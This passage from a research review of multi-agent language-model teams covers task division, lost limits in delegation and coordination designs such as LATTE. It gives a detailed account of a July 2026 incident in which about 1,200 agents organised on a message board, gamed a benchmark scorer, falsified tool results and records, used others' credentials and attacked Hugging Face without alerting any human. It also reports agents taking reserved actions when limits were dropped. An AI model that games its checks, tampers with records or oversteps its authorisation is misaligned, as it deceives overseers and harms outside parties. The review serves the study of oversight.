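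The manager therefore has to specify which votes count. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the package is good, the team releases it about 80% of the time when it votes on the two conditions and about 70% when it votes directly on the release. If the package meets just one condition, the team wrongly releases it about 9% of the time when it votes on the conditions and about 7% when it votes on the release. A company that fears a faulty release more than a delay might prefer the direct vote. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit of either vote would probably be smaller in practice. And if the team can run the tests, it doesn't need to vote on whether they pass.

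### Missions and roles

People usually give language-model agents goals in words. They can give every agent the same mission, give each agent its own role, or do both. The coding team's mission might be to deliver a package that handles any file a customer could reasonably supply, while C's role might be to test the parser. The mission covers the empty file but doesn't assign it to any agent, and C's role leaves out the purpose of the tests.

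Dochkina recommends that developers define "mission and values, not role assignments". When the agents in a Claude or DeepSeek team chose their roles in turn, the team scored 4 out of 4 for relevance to the mission. But Dochkina reports no comparable score for agents with fixed roles, and a plan can serve a mission well while ignoring its limits. Dochkina also proposes a division, still theoretical, in which only humans set the mission and values while agents can adjust details such as batch size.

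Narrow roles seem to make agents overlook the wider goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 jobs in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting proposals based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful, such as raising a bank's profits through discriminatory lending. In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not. Agents focused on their own tasks ignored emails about the concerns and later stopped writing to the senders.

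### Do acceptable agents make an acceptable team?

Shen and colleagues found that teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals but worse on ethics than a single agent running the same model. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more jobs, which earned them high ethics scores, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

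The result depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting but stayed at 0.14 in a job recommending news articles. The GPT models mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a job in which agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. Staying within the budget would mean treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half of the cases.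 The agents were not told which goal came first, so they had to decide.

A single agent usually gave more weight to catching sepsis than a team of one manager and eight coders did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But in the news job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot infer a team's behavior from how its model behaves alone, or from how the same team behaves on another job.

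The manager had split the program into eight parts, and the coders mostly stayed within theirs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program and notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the advantage to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. This explanation fitted the news job less well.

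Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider safety. Nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Two other changes worked better on the sepsis job:

| Change to the team | Average rise in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| The manager writes a safety document for all the coders | 15 points |
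| One coder becomes the safety lead and may change any file | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

The safety lead made the team more likely to test the whole program and fix it. The document hardly affected testing, but it apparently made coders more cautious in their own parts. A shared statement of the goal helped somewhat, but the team did better when one agent was also responsible for the overall result and had the authority to change it. In the coding job, this would mean having one agent try the finished package as a customer would.

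Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models in these experiments. A manager assigned the tasks, so a team that chooses its own tasks might behave differently. The researchers also judged teams against the single agent's choice, which is a reasonable way to test whether a team changes a model's behaviour but does not show that the single agent made the right trade-off.

An attacker can also deliberately combine harmless-looking subtasks into a harmful whole. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2025, as Srinivasan and colleagues note, that an attacker can use two individually safe models together to carry out a harmful task that neither can reliably do alone.

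### What agents leave out when they pass on subtasks

An agent that delegates work has to restate part of the goal, and the next agent may see only this restatement. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a helper agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as an example of an agent passing on a task without its limits.

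Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. For example, agents could check and prepare supplier payments but could not send them without the user's approval. The software let them send the payments anyway. Averaged over five models, the results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Tasks in which agents took a reserved action | Tasks with all required steps completed |
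|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | About 85% |
| Peers without a supervisor | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Supervisors and workers | 11.7% | 97.1% |

Adding layers of supervisors made the problem worse. Agents took reserved actions in 2.7% of tasks with one layer and in 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the losses happened the first time an agent passed on the task, however many layers there were. Giving agents specialized roles had no consistent effect. In teams with two layers, it raised the rate of reserved actions for three models, lowered it for one and left it unchanged for another.

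The low figure for peers is encouraging for teams that organize themselves, but peers did not always pass on the limits. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit was weakened or missing in at least 40% of peer runs, yet the agents took a reserved action in at most 0.5%. The model seems to have been cautious even without the limit. When Sol supervised workers running the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, the workers took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when they also ran Sol.

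Stopping conditions are easy to lose because they have several parts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied conditions that forbid an action until somebody resolves a problem. In one example, an agent may not send a document outside the company until the security team has approved it. The researchers produced messages in which one agent hands work to the next, and counted how often each part of the condition disappeared or became weaker:

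| Part of the condition | Example | Lost after repeated summarizing | Lost when merged into an existing plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | Do not send the document | 86.1% | 52.8% |
| Unresolved problem | Security approval is missing | 73.6% | 40.3% |
| Who can resolve it | The security team | 88.9% | 52.8% |
| What to do meanwhile | Request approval | 54.2% | 34.7% |

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose kinds of message that they expected to weaken the conditions and told the receiving agent to treat a mere warning as no obstacle. The experiment is more informative about which part matters most. With the damaged messages, agents chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring all four parts reduced the rate to zero. Restoring everything except the order to stop left it at 7.0%, while leaving out any other single part still gave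 zero. A message that mentions the missing approval therefore also has to state that the agent may not act without it.

Summaries lose limits on the use of information more easily than the information itself. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) scored how well each survived, where 1 means that everything survived word for word. Limits scored about 0.80 when summaries could be any length and 0.57 when they were capped at 25 words, while facts needed for the task stayed close to 1. When a limit was as vague as "use discretion", agents revealed private information in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with fewer than 15% when the limit was explicit.

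Agents can also lose facts whose importance depends on a rule. In *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026), agents checked bank customers. Suppose a customer shares a name with a politician who requires extra checks, but has a different date of birth and nationality. If one agent omits those differences, the next may investigate an ordinary customer. If it omits a hidden owner of the customer's company, the next may approve an account it should have investigated. In teams with an orchestrator, Qwen2.5-32B lost 22 of 26 such facts, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1 of 18. These samples are small. Better models will not necessarily solve the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost limits far more often than the weaker Nano in Xu and colleagues' tests.

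There is less direct evidence about priorities. The user in the sepsis job set none, so the manager had none to leave out. The job still shows why a priority is hard to divide among agents. Whether a missed case matters more than the budget affects all eight parts of the program, but a coder can finish its own part without considering the question.

Asking agents to copy their instructions exactly may not be enough to preserve them. In an experiment in *Harness as a Language* (2026), agents prompted to copy instructions word for word still lost or badly distorted them after several handovers. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found that agents also often distorted search questions when delegating them, and that delegation did not consistently improve accuracy.

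A more reliable method is to keep the original goal outside the chain of messages. Xu and colleagues added a separate component that read the user's request and checked every action against it. This reduced reserved actions with every model and lowered the overall completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points. They also tried having the agents pass down a list of permissions that each agent could narrow but not widen. This stopped all reserved actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the required actions.

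*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes writing the goal at three levels. A contract for the whole system covers the final result, the total budget and any prohibitions. Each agent has a contract for its own work, and each handover has one that includes what happens if an agent fails or takes too long. For the coding team, the system's contract could require the package to handle every file that its documentation allows, even if no agent's contract mentions empty files. Somebody would still have to test the finished package against that requirement.

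## How did 1,200 OpenAI agents divide work in July 2026?

In the experiments described so far, people put the agents into teams. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents separately when they formed a team by themselves. Roughly 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The fullest account of how the agents organised is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which three outside researchers analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

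### From separate tests to a shared message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can break into software. Each agent had one target program with one known flaw. To pass, it had to exploit that flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the permitted flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

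On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service. It left a request for help where they could see it, which started a message board. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

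Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. That would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the flag. But some had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this, so the agents spent days trying to disguise their cheating.

### Who gave out the work?

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task as the founder discovered the board. It had a much larger budget, so it could run longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. This successor saw "too many duplicate efforts" and began to delegate.

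Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. These figures are rough because they compare counts that used two different methods of recognising an assignment.

The successor had more influence than its share of assignments suggests, because agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that descended from the successor's assignments. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could be from about 15% to 50%.

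Smith's contract net allows the same kind of subcontracting. But the agents on the board posted questions, ideas and offers of help instead of numerical bids, and often chose their work after reading what others had posted. About 53% of messages shared information or ideas, about 27% asked for something, and only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as assignments and plans. These percentages exclude files and messages that the researchers could not classify. The researchers sorted messages mainly by their opening words, so an assignment inside a reply would count as information.

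By 10 July, most messages concerned three projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with records of the agents' actions, and tricking the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face arose from this work, because agents hoped to find information there about how the scorer operated. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed that it worked. A third agent abandoned its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack.

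Hundreds of agents then changed tasks within hours. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. New coordinators assigned agents to different "lanes" of the attack. One of these coordinators had just made the most important breakthrough, so agents seem to have gained authority partly by finding something useful. The successor sent some assignments but was not among the main coordinators.

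Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group had shut them down. They included all eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. This does not prove that the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members had also stopped and the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

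### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot learn how the scorer handles its submission. A group can learn this if one agent submits and arranges for the others to see what happens next. The submitting agent risked failing its own task, but some agents volunteered. The successor later told several long-running agents to recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets.

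The recruiters were looking for agents with little to lose, or a low "cost" in Gerkey and Matarić's terms. These included agents with little time left and, apparently, agents that had already seen the calculated flag, which the group believed the scorer would disqualify. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost while the result "saves hundreds". The first agent apparently gave in, though the researchers could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

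The group underestimated what it lost by sacrificing the runs of supposedly disqualified agents, which could still have passed by submitting the flag. Asking each agent how confident it was would not have exposed the error, because they all held the same false belief about the scorer.

Some agents refused to take the risk. The agent that had first proposed these experiments prepared an ambitious one, but removed it minutes before submitting because it estimated that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit to the group.

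### HOLD, VETO and owners

Agents working on shared files ran into the same kinds of conflict as the coding teams in earlier experiments, and they developed rules to deal with these conflicts. An agent could use HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal, and an "owner" had the sole right to change a shared item. The rules were only customs, so an agent could ignore them.

Sometimes they worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The countdown had much the same effect as MURDOCH's time-limited contracts.

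At other times, the rules gave only an appearance of agreement. One agent announced a risky step and invited vetoes, but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs kept blocking a shared queue while the agent ignored requests to pause.

Agents also had trouble knowing who had sent a message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Nineteen agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which let others check that messages came from the same sender. They signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

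*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the incident as "days of sustained, coordinated work". That describes the effort fairly, but Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Some experiments would have been impossible for one agent alone, yet by 13 July the group had found no general way to fool the scorer it imagined.

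### What could OpenAI have predicted?

OpenAI had good reason to expect agents to communicate without permission, because they had already done so. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a note to others on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

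In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using, which erased their messages. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day. OpenAI explains that the leaders handling the security response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

There was another warning sign in the internal model's training. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and believes the unauthorised communication came from the collaboration training. When OpenAI later reviewed one training run, it found that the more serious cases had become much more common as the run progressed.

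A later experiment in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Agents sought help from other agents much more often when their instructions stated that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this "crude evidence", and a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for training.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", by which it means impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But OpenAI could have known about each of these before 8 July. The benchmark's creators had warned about impossible tasks, OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and its staff had seen agents exchanging messages. Agents had also used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face in May, though it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this in July.

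The scale of the coordination was harder to predict, because small details of the agents' setup can change it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents shared a storage area but did not know that other agents existed. One model's agents coordinated in 50 of 50 simulated worlds, but in only 1 of 50 when the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents began coordinating after the researchers added one configuration line that listed a shared board. The agents in July had no such line and found one another without help.

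OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Tests of ChatGPT could therefore have misled people about how the model would behave in the evaluation.

Testing agents one at a time also would not have revealed how strongly they influenced each other. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If agents had decided independently, participation above 90% would have required nearly every agent to favour the attack on its own, but on the board, each new participant gave the others another reason to join.

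### Can anyone trace who was responsible?

The researchers could usually identify who had written a message. They asked AI agents to trace a random sample of 100 messages, and the agents traced 93 to a specific action and another 6 only to an agent, leaving one without a known author. This is far more accurate than the automated failure attribution described earlier, but identifying who wrote a message is easier than identifying what caused a failure.

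It is much less clear which agent caused the attack. PHASEONE10841 founded the main board, but other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. Without the founder's message, the agents might have gathered there instead. The founder also asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, several agents looked for them, and one found them. If that agent had failed, another might have done so later. So perhaps no single agent's step counts as a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. OpenAI's decision to restart the evaluations might count, but it would not appear in any agent's transcript.

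At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The researchers found only cases that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use different records from those OpenAI gave the researchers.

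Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice. One left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and often accepted the attackers' view of events uncritically. The researchers found no sign that the analysts had lied but were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

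The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit, after receiving more data, that it was part of an agent's name, usually the successor's. If they had stopped earlier, they might have overlooked the agent that gave out perhaps more work than any other.

According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after finding that they held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced.

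### A goal that nobody set

OpenAI had told each agent to break into its own target through one specified flaw. Nobody told the agents to defeat the scorer together, but those with impossible tasks all faced the same obstacle, so a general method of cheating would help them all.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts identify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

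| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined without an assignment, so the attack was closer to free choice from a shared list than to central control.

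Some agents treated messages from others as permission. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it now had authorisation. It had recognised the limit but dropped it when another agent told it to proceed, whereas in Xu and colleagues' delegation experiments, limits were lost before they reached the agent.

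A few agents objected to some or all of the attack. One called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. When another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed. But the agent that vetoed the email had also found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

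No agent tried to alert a human, and the researchers found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

Most of the agents readily helped one another, sharing discoveries that brought them no benefit, and the researchers saw no sign of free-riding. Difference rewards and similar methods are meant to produce this kind of cooperation, but here it served a goal that the agents' developer had never approved. Better cooperation would probably have made the attack more damaging.

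### How much can one incident establish?

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from its last week. They did not investigate the earlier boards, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's research systems or the quality of the company's safeguards. They also could not run new tests on the internal model.

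OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

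OpenAI's own account covers a longer period, from May to late July, but the outside researchers did not check it. The two accounts largely agree on the main events, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts, because OpenAI supplied the researchers' data and used their findings in its own report.

Neither account can establish how often agents organise themselves this way. The 1,200 agents read the same board and influenced one another, so they are closer to one case than to 1,200 separate ones. The researchers also obtained most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, which left out those that never looked for it or never found it.

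Some evidence suggests that the incident was not unique. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had improvised message boards since at least May, and there have been reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) cites a post from September titled "Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board". But these reports cover only boards that somebody noticed. To estimate how common such boards are, researchers would also need to count the runs in which agents could have contacted one another and did not.

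## Which designs let agents choose tasks and still leave a usable record?

The agents on OpenAI's message board had owners, holds and vetoes, but any agent could ignore them. Ordinary software can enforce such rules. If an agent has to claim a task through a program before starting work, the program can record the first claim and reject a second.

One such design is LATTE (Language Agent Teams for Task Evolution), which Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*.

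### A shared task graph

A LATTE team has one lead and several workers, all running the same language model. They share a task graph, which lists the tasks and links each one to the tasks it depends on. Each task has a status, such as pending or done, and the name of its agent, if any. A task is ready when it is pending and everything it depends on is done.

The lead first gets up to five turns to create a starting graph. The team then works in rounds. In each round, a program finds the ready tasks, activates the agents that have something to do, lets them act in parallel and updates the graph. Agents can change the graph in seven ways:

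| Operation | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Lead or worker | Adds a task and links it to the tasks it depends on |
| Assign | Lead | Gives a pending task to a worker |
| Claim | Worker | Takes a ready task that no other agent holds |
| Complete | The task's owner | Marks the task done |
| Release | Lead | Removes the owner and makes the task pending again |
| Close | Lead | Marks the task done without waiting for its owner |
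| Verify | Lead | Adds a review of a finished task |

These permissions follow from what each agent can see. A worker sees its own task and the ones directly before it, so it may add tasks and finish its own. The lead sees the whole graph, though not the workers' full traces, so only the lead may use operations that affect other agents' work.

In the algorithm published by Mieczkowski and colleagues, the program applies all the agents' actions at the end of each round. The paper describes the lead as reviewing the workers' proposed changes and merging them into one consistent graph, but the lead's instructions include no command for accepting or rejecting a proposal. If two workers claim the same task in one round, the program accepts the first claim it processes and sends the other worker an error message.

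### The coding job in LATTE

Suppose A leads the coding team, and B and C are the workers. The instructions forbid the lead to edit files, so B and C do all the writing. A run might go like this:

| Round | What happens |
|---|---|
| Planning | A discovers the parser, the tests and the documentation, which depends on the parser |
| 1 | A assigns the parser to B, and C claims the tests |
| 2 | B claims the parser, then stops responding |
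| 4 | C completes the tests |
| 7 | The program alerts A that B has done nothing for four rounds, and A releases the parser |
| 8 | C claims the parser |
| 10 | C completes the parser |
| 11 | A calls for verification of the parser, and C claims the documentation |
| 12 | B, now responding again, claims the review |
| 13 | B completes the review, and C completes the documentation |
| 14 | A discovers the release, which depends on all the other tasks |
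| 15 | C claims the release |
| 16 | C completes the release |

If the parser later crashes on an empty file, this history shows that A first gave the parser to B, but C wrote it and B reviewed it. It also shows that C wrote the tests, which might explain why neither the parser nor the tests allowed for an empty file.

An investigator needs the whole history for this, because the final graph leaves out some of it. Release deletes the owner's name, so the final graph would show only C's name on the parser. Close leaves the owner's name on a finished task even if the owner never reported finishing it.

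A adds the release last because, under LATTE's formal definitions, a new task can wait for existing ones, but no operation can make an existing task wait for a new one. If A had created the release during planning, it would have become ready in round 13 even if B was still reviewing the parser. According to the lead's instructions, however, later tasks do wait for a review, so a developer should check what the software does before relying on it.

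### How LATTE compares with other teams

Mieczkowski and colleagues ran 300 trials with teams of five agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The jobs were analysing a dataset, fixing eight bugs in a program and extending a software library. They compared LATTE with four other designs: a leader directing workers by message, five peers without a leader, a task graph that nobody could change after planning, and MetaGPT, a pipeline of fixed roles such as architect and engineer. The token and time figures cover only successful trials.

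| Design | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Peers | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Fixed graph | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

Agents in LATTE teams also overwrote each other's work less often, an average of 4.3 times per trial, compared with 22.8 in teams with a leader and 35.4 in teams of peers.

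The reduction in token use is clearer than the gain in accuracy. LATTE was not significantly faster or more accurate than the peers. Most of its lead came from the library job, where it scored 40% and the peers scored 27%. The fixed graph also scored 40% on that job, probably because the required functions were known in advance. MetaGPT scored low partly because it often put files in locations that did not match the tests.

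The leader-led teams and the peers had no shared task list and coordinated only by message. The experiment therefore suggests that a shared, up-to-date task list helps, but not that LATTE's graph and lead work better than a plain list that lets only one agent claim each task.

Leads released stalled tasks in 36% of trials and called for verification in 19%. Trials with verification averaged 18.1 rounds, compared with 8.1 for those without. Mieczkowski and colleagues conclude that leads asked for verification when the work was hard, but verification also adds rounds. In the 81% of trials where the lead never called for verification, a task could count as done once its own worker marked it complete.

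Leads were active in 31% of rounds, about twice as often as with a fixed graph, and Mieczkowski and colleagues accept that planning may take more work than it saves on short jobs.

### Claims that expire and tasks with owners

A team can use some of these devices without adopting the whole design. Exclusive claims stop two agents from starting the same task, a repeated problem for the self-claiming teams in Mieczkowski and colleagues' earlier study. But an agent may claim a task and then stop working. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task board on which such a task stays marked as in progress forever.

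A claim with a time limit, often called a lease, returns the task to the list when it expires. The limit is hard to choose. With a five-minute limit, B would lose the parser during a ten-minute test run, and C might start writing a second one. With a one-hour limit, an abandoned parser could hold up the team for an hour. Letting agents renew their claims helps, but an agent stuck in a loop can keep renewing. LATTE's alert has a similar gap. It responds to four rounds without any action, so an agent that keeps acting without making progress won't trigger it. *LeaseGuard* (2026) combines leases on shared resources with checks on the health of the current holder.

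Expiry also creates a problem if the first owner comes back. Once A has released the parser, LATTE does not let B mark it complete, but none of the seven operations controls who can edit the file, so B could still overwrite C's version. *Web2BigTable* (2026) describes avoiding this kind of conflict by having each worker write only in its own slot of a shared document, though somebody then has to combine the slots.

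A task's new owner also needs to know how far the old one got. In a small simulation by Hunt and colleagues, a written note could replace an agent's history only when it listed the facts needed for the next step.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system that tracks whether each agent is still running instead of using time limits. If a task's owner has stopped without finishing, any agent that needs the result builds it from whatever the owner had shared. Agents don't have to guess whether the owner will return, but two of them may build the same thing.

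Naming an owner for each task also helps keep agents from leaving it undone because each assumes another is doing it. The other agents know whom to ask about the task, but they may have to wait for its owner. DeLM limits this delay by allowing each agent only one unfinished claim, so no agent can reserve the whole job.

An owner's name is less informative when a task passes through several agents. In DEALS, where agents pass tasks to their neighbours, Huang and colleagues attach four facts to each task: which agents have worked on it, which agent last forwarded it, how many times it has been forwarded, and how many times it has been split. An investigator could not use these facts to reconstruct the task's full route or tell which agent did which part.

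### Identifying the agents

A record of task owners is useful only if each name always refers to the same agent. The model's name is not enough, since all 16 agents in Carlini's compiler project were copies of Claude. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for agent instances, which are running copies with their own users, tools and histories. An identifier could also link helper agents to the agent that created them, which an ordinary login token cannot do.

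Stable identifiers prevent an investigator from blaming the wrong copy of an agent. Having agents also sign their messages cryptographically makes it harder for one agent to post under another's name. The drawbacks include extra checks and some loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out valuable targets.

An identifier does not prove which model is behind it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that somebody could register a valid identifier, build a good reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. Their framework supplements the identifier with a fingerprint of the model, a profile of its usual behaviour, and a time-limited grant of authority from a human owner. If an agent's behaviour stops matching the model it is supposed to run, the system can flag a possible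 swap.

This check could be difficult to apply to self-organising teams. C may behave quite differently as a tester and as a release manager, so a strict check might raise false alarms, while a loose one might miss a real swap.

### Tests at handover

An entry marked "done" is weak evidence that the work succeeded. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 real delegations on their board and found that three had failed, but the board listed all three as done. Requiring work to pass an acceptance test before the next agent uses it can stop faults from spreading.

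In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind require such tests before any task is delegated, a rule they call contract-first decomposition. If a result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegating agent keeps splitting the task until every part has a test. When the work passes, the delegating agent signs a statement naming the agent that did it, the task, the date and the specification.

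These statements can cover a whole chain. Suppose A delegates the parser to B, and B delegates part of it to C. B tests C's part and passes the signed results to A. A then checks B's own work and whether B tested C's part properly. A doesn't have to monitor C directly, but it depends on the quality of B's tests.

Tomašev and colleagues find that common protocols lack these features. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepts that a task is complete once it is marked that way, without further verification. MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to limit an agent to part of a tool's functions, such as reading files but not changing them. The researchers suggest adding a field to A2A that states what evidence a task requires, so that an agent that can't supply it has to decline the task.

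Testing every handover takes time and money, so Tomašev and colleagues would let agents skip the procedure for short, low-risk tasks. Requiring tests also limits flexibility, because some work, such as exploring an unfamiliar bug, may not divide into parts that anyone can test in advance. And a test checks only what its author thought of. If the parser's contract does not mention empty files, B could receive a signed statement for a parser that crashes on them.

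Under the framework, agents also save their partial work so that a replacement can continue it. Waiting periods or fees discourage repeated transfers of a task between barely qualified agents. For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. Asking a human leaves the more useful record, because it shows that a person approved the next step.

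Tomašev and colleagues propose all this but report no experiments. One part of their proposal, narrowing permissions with each handover, resembles the rule that blocked many required actions in Xu and colleagues' tests.

### Who may change the rules?

Somebody has to decide how long claims last and which tasks need a review. Dochkina proposes dividing such decisions into three levels:

- **People decide.** Only people can set the mission, the values and the agents' right to abstain.
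- **People approve.** The system proposes standards, including performance measures and audit rules, and people accept or reject them.
- **The system decides.** The system tunes its own coordination protocol, including batch sizes and thresholds, by running different versions and comparing the results.

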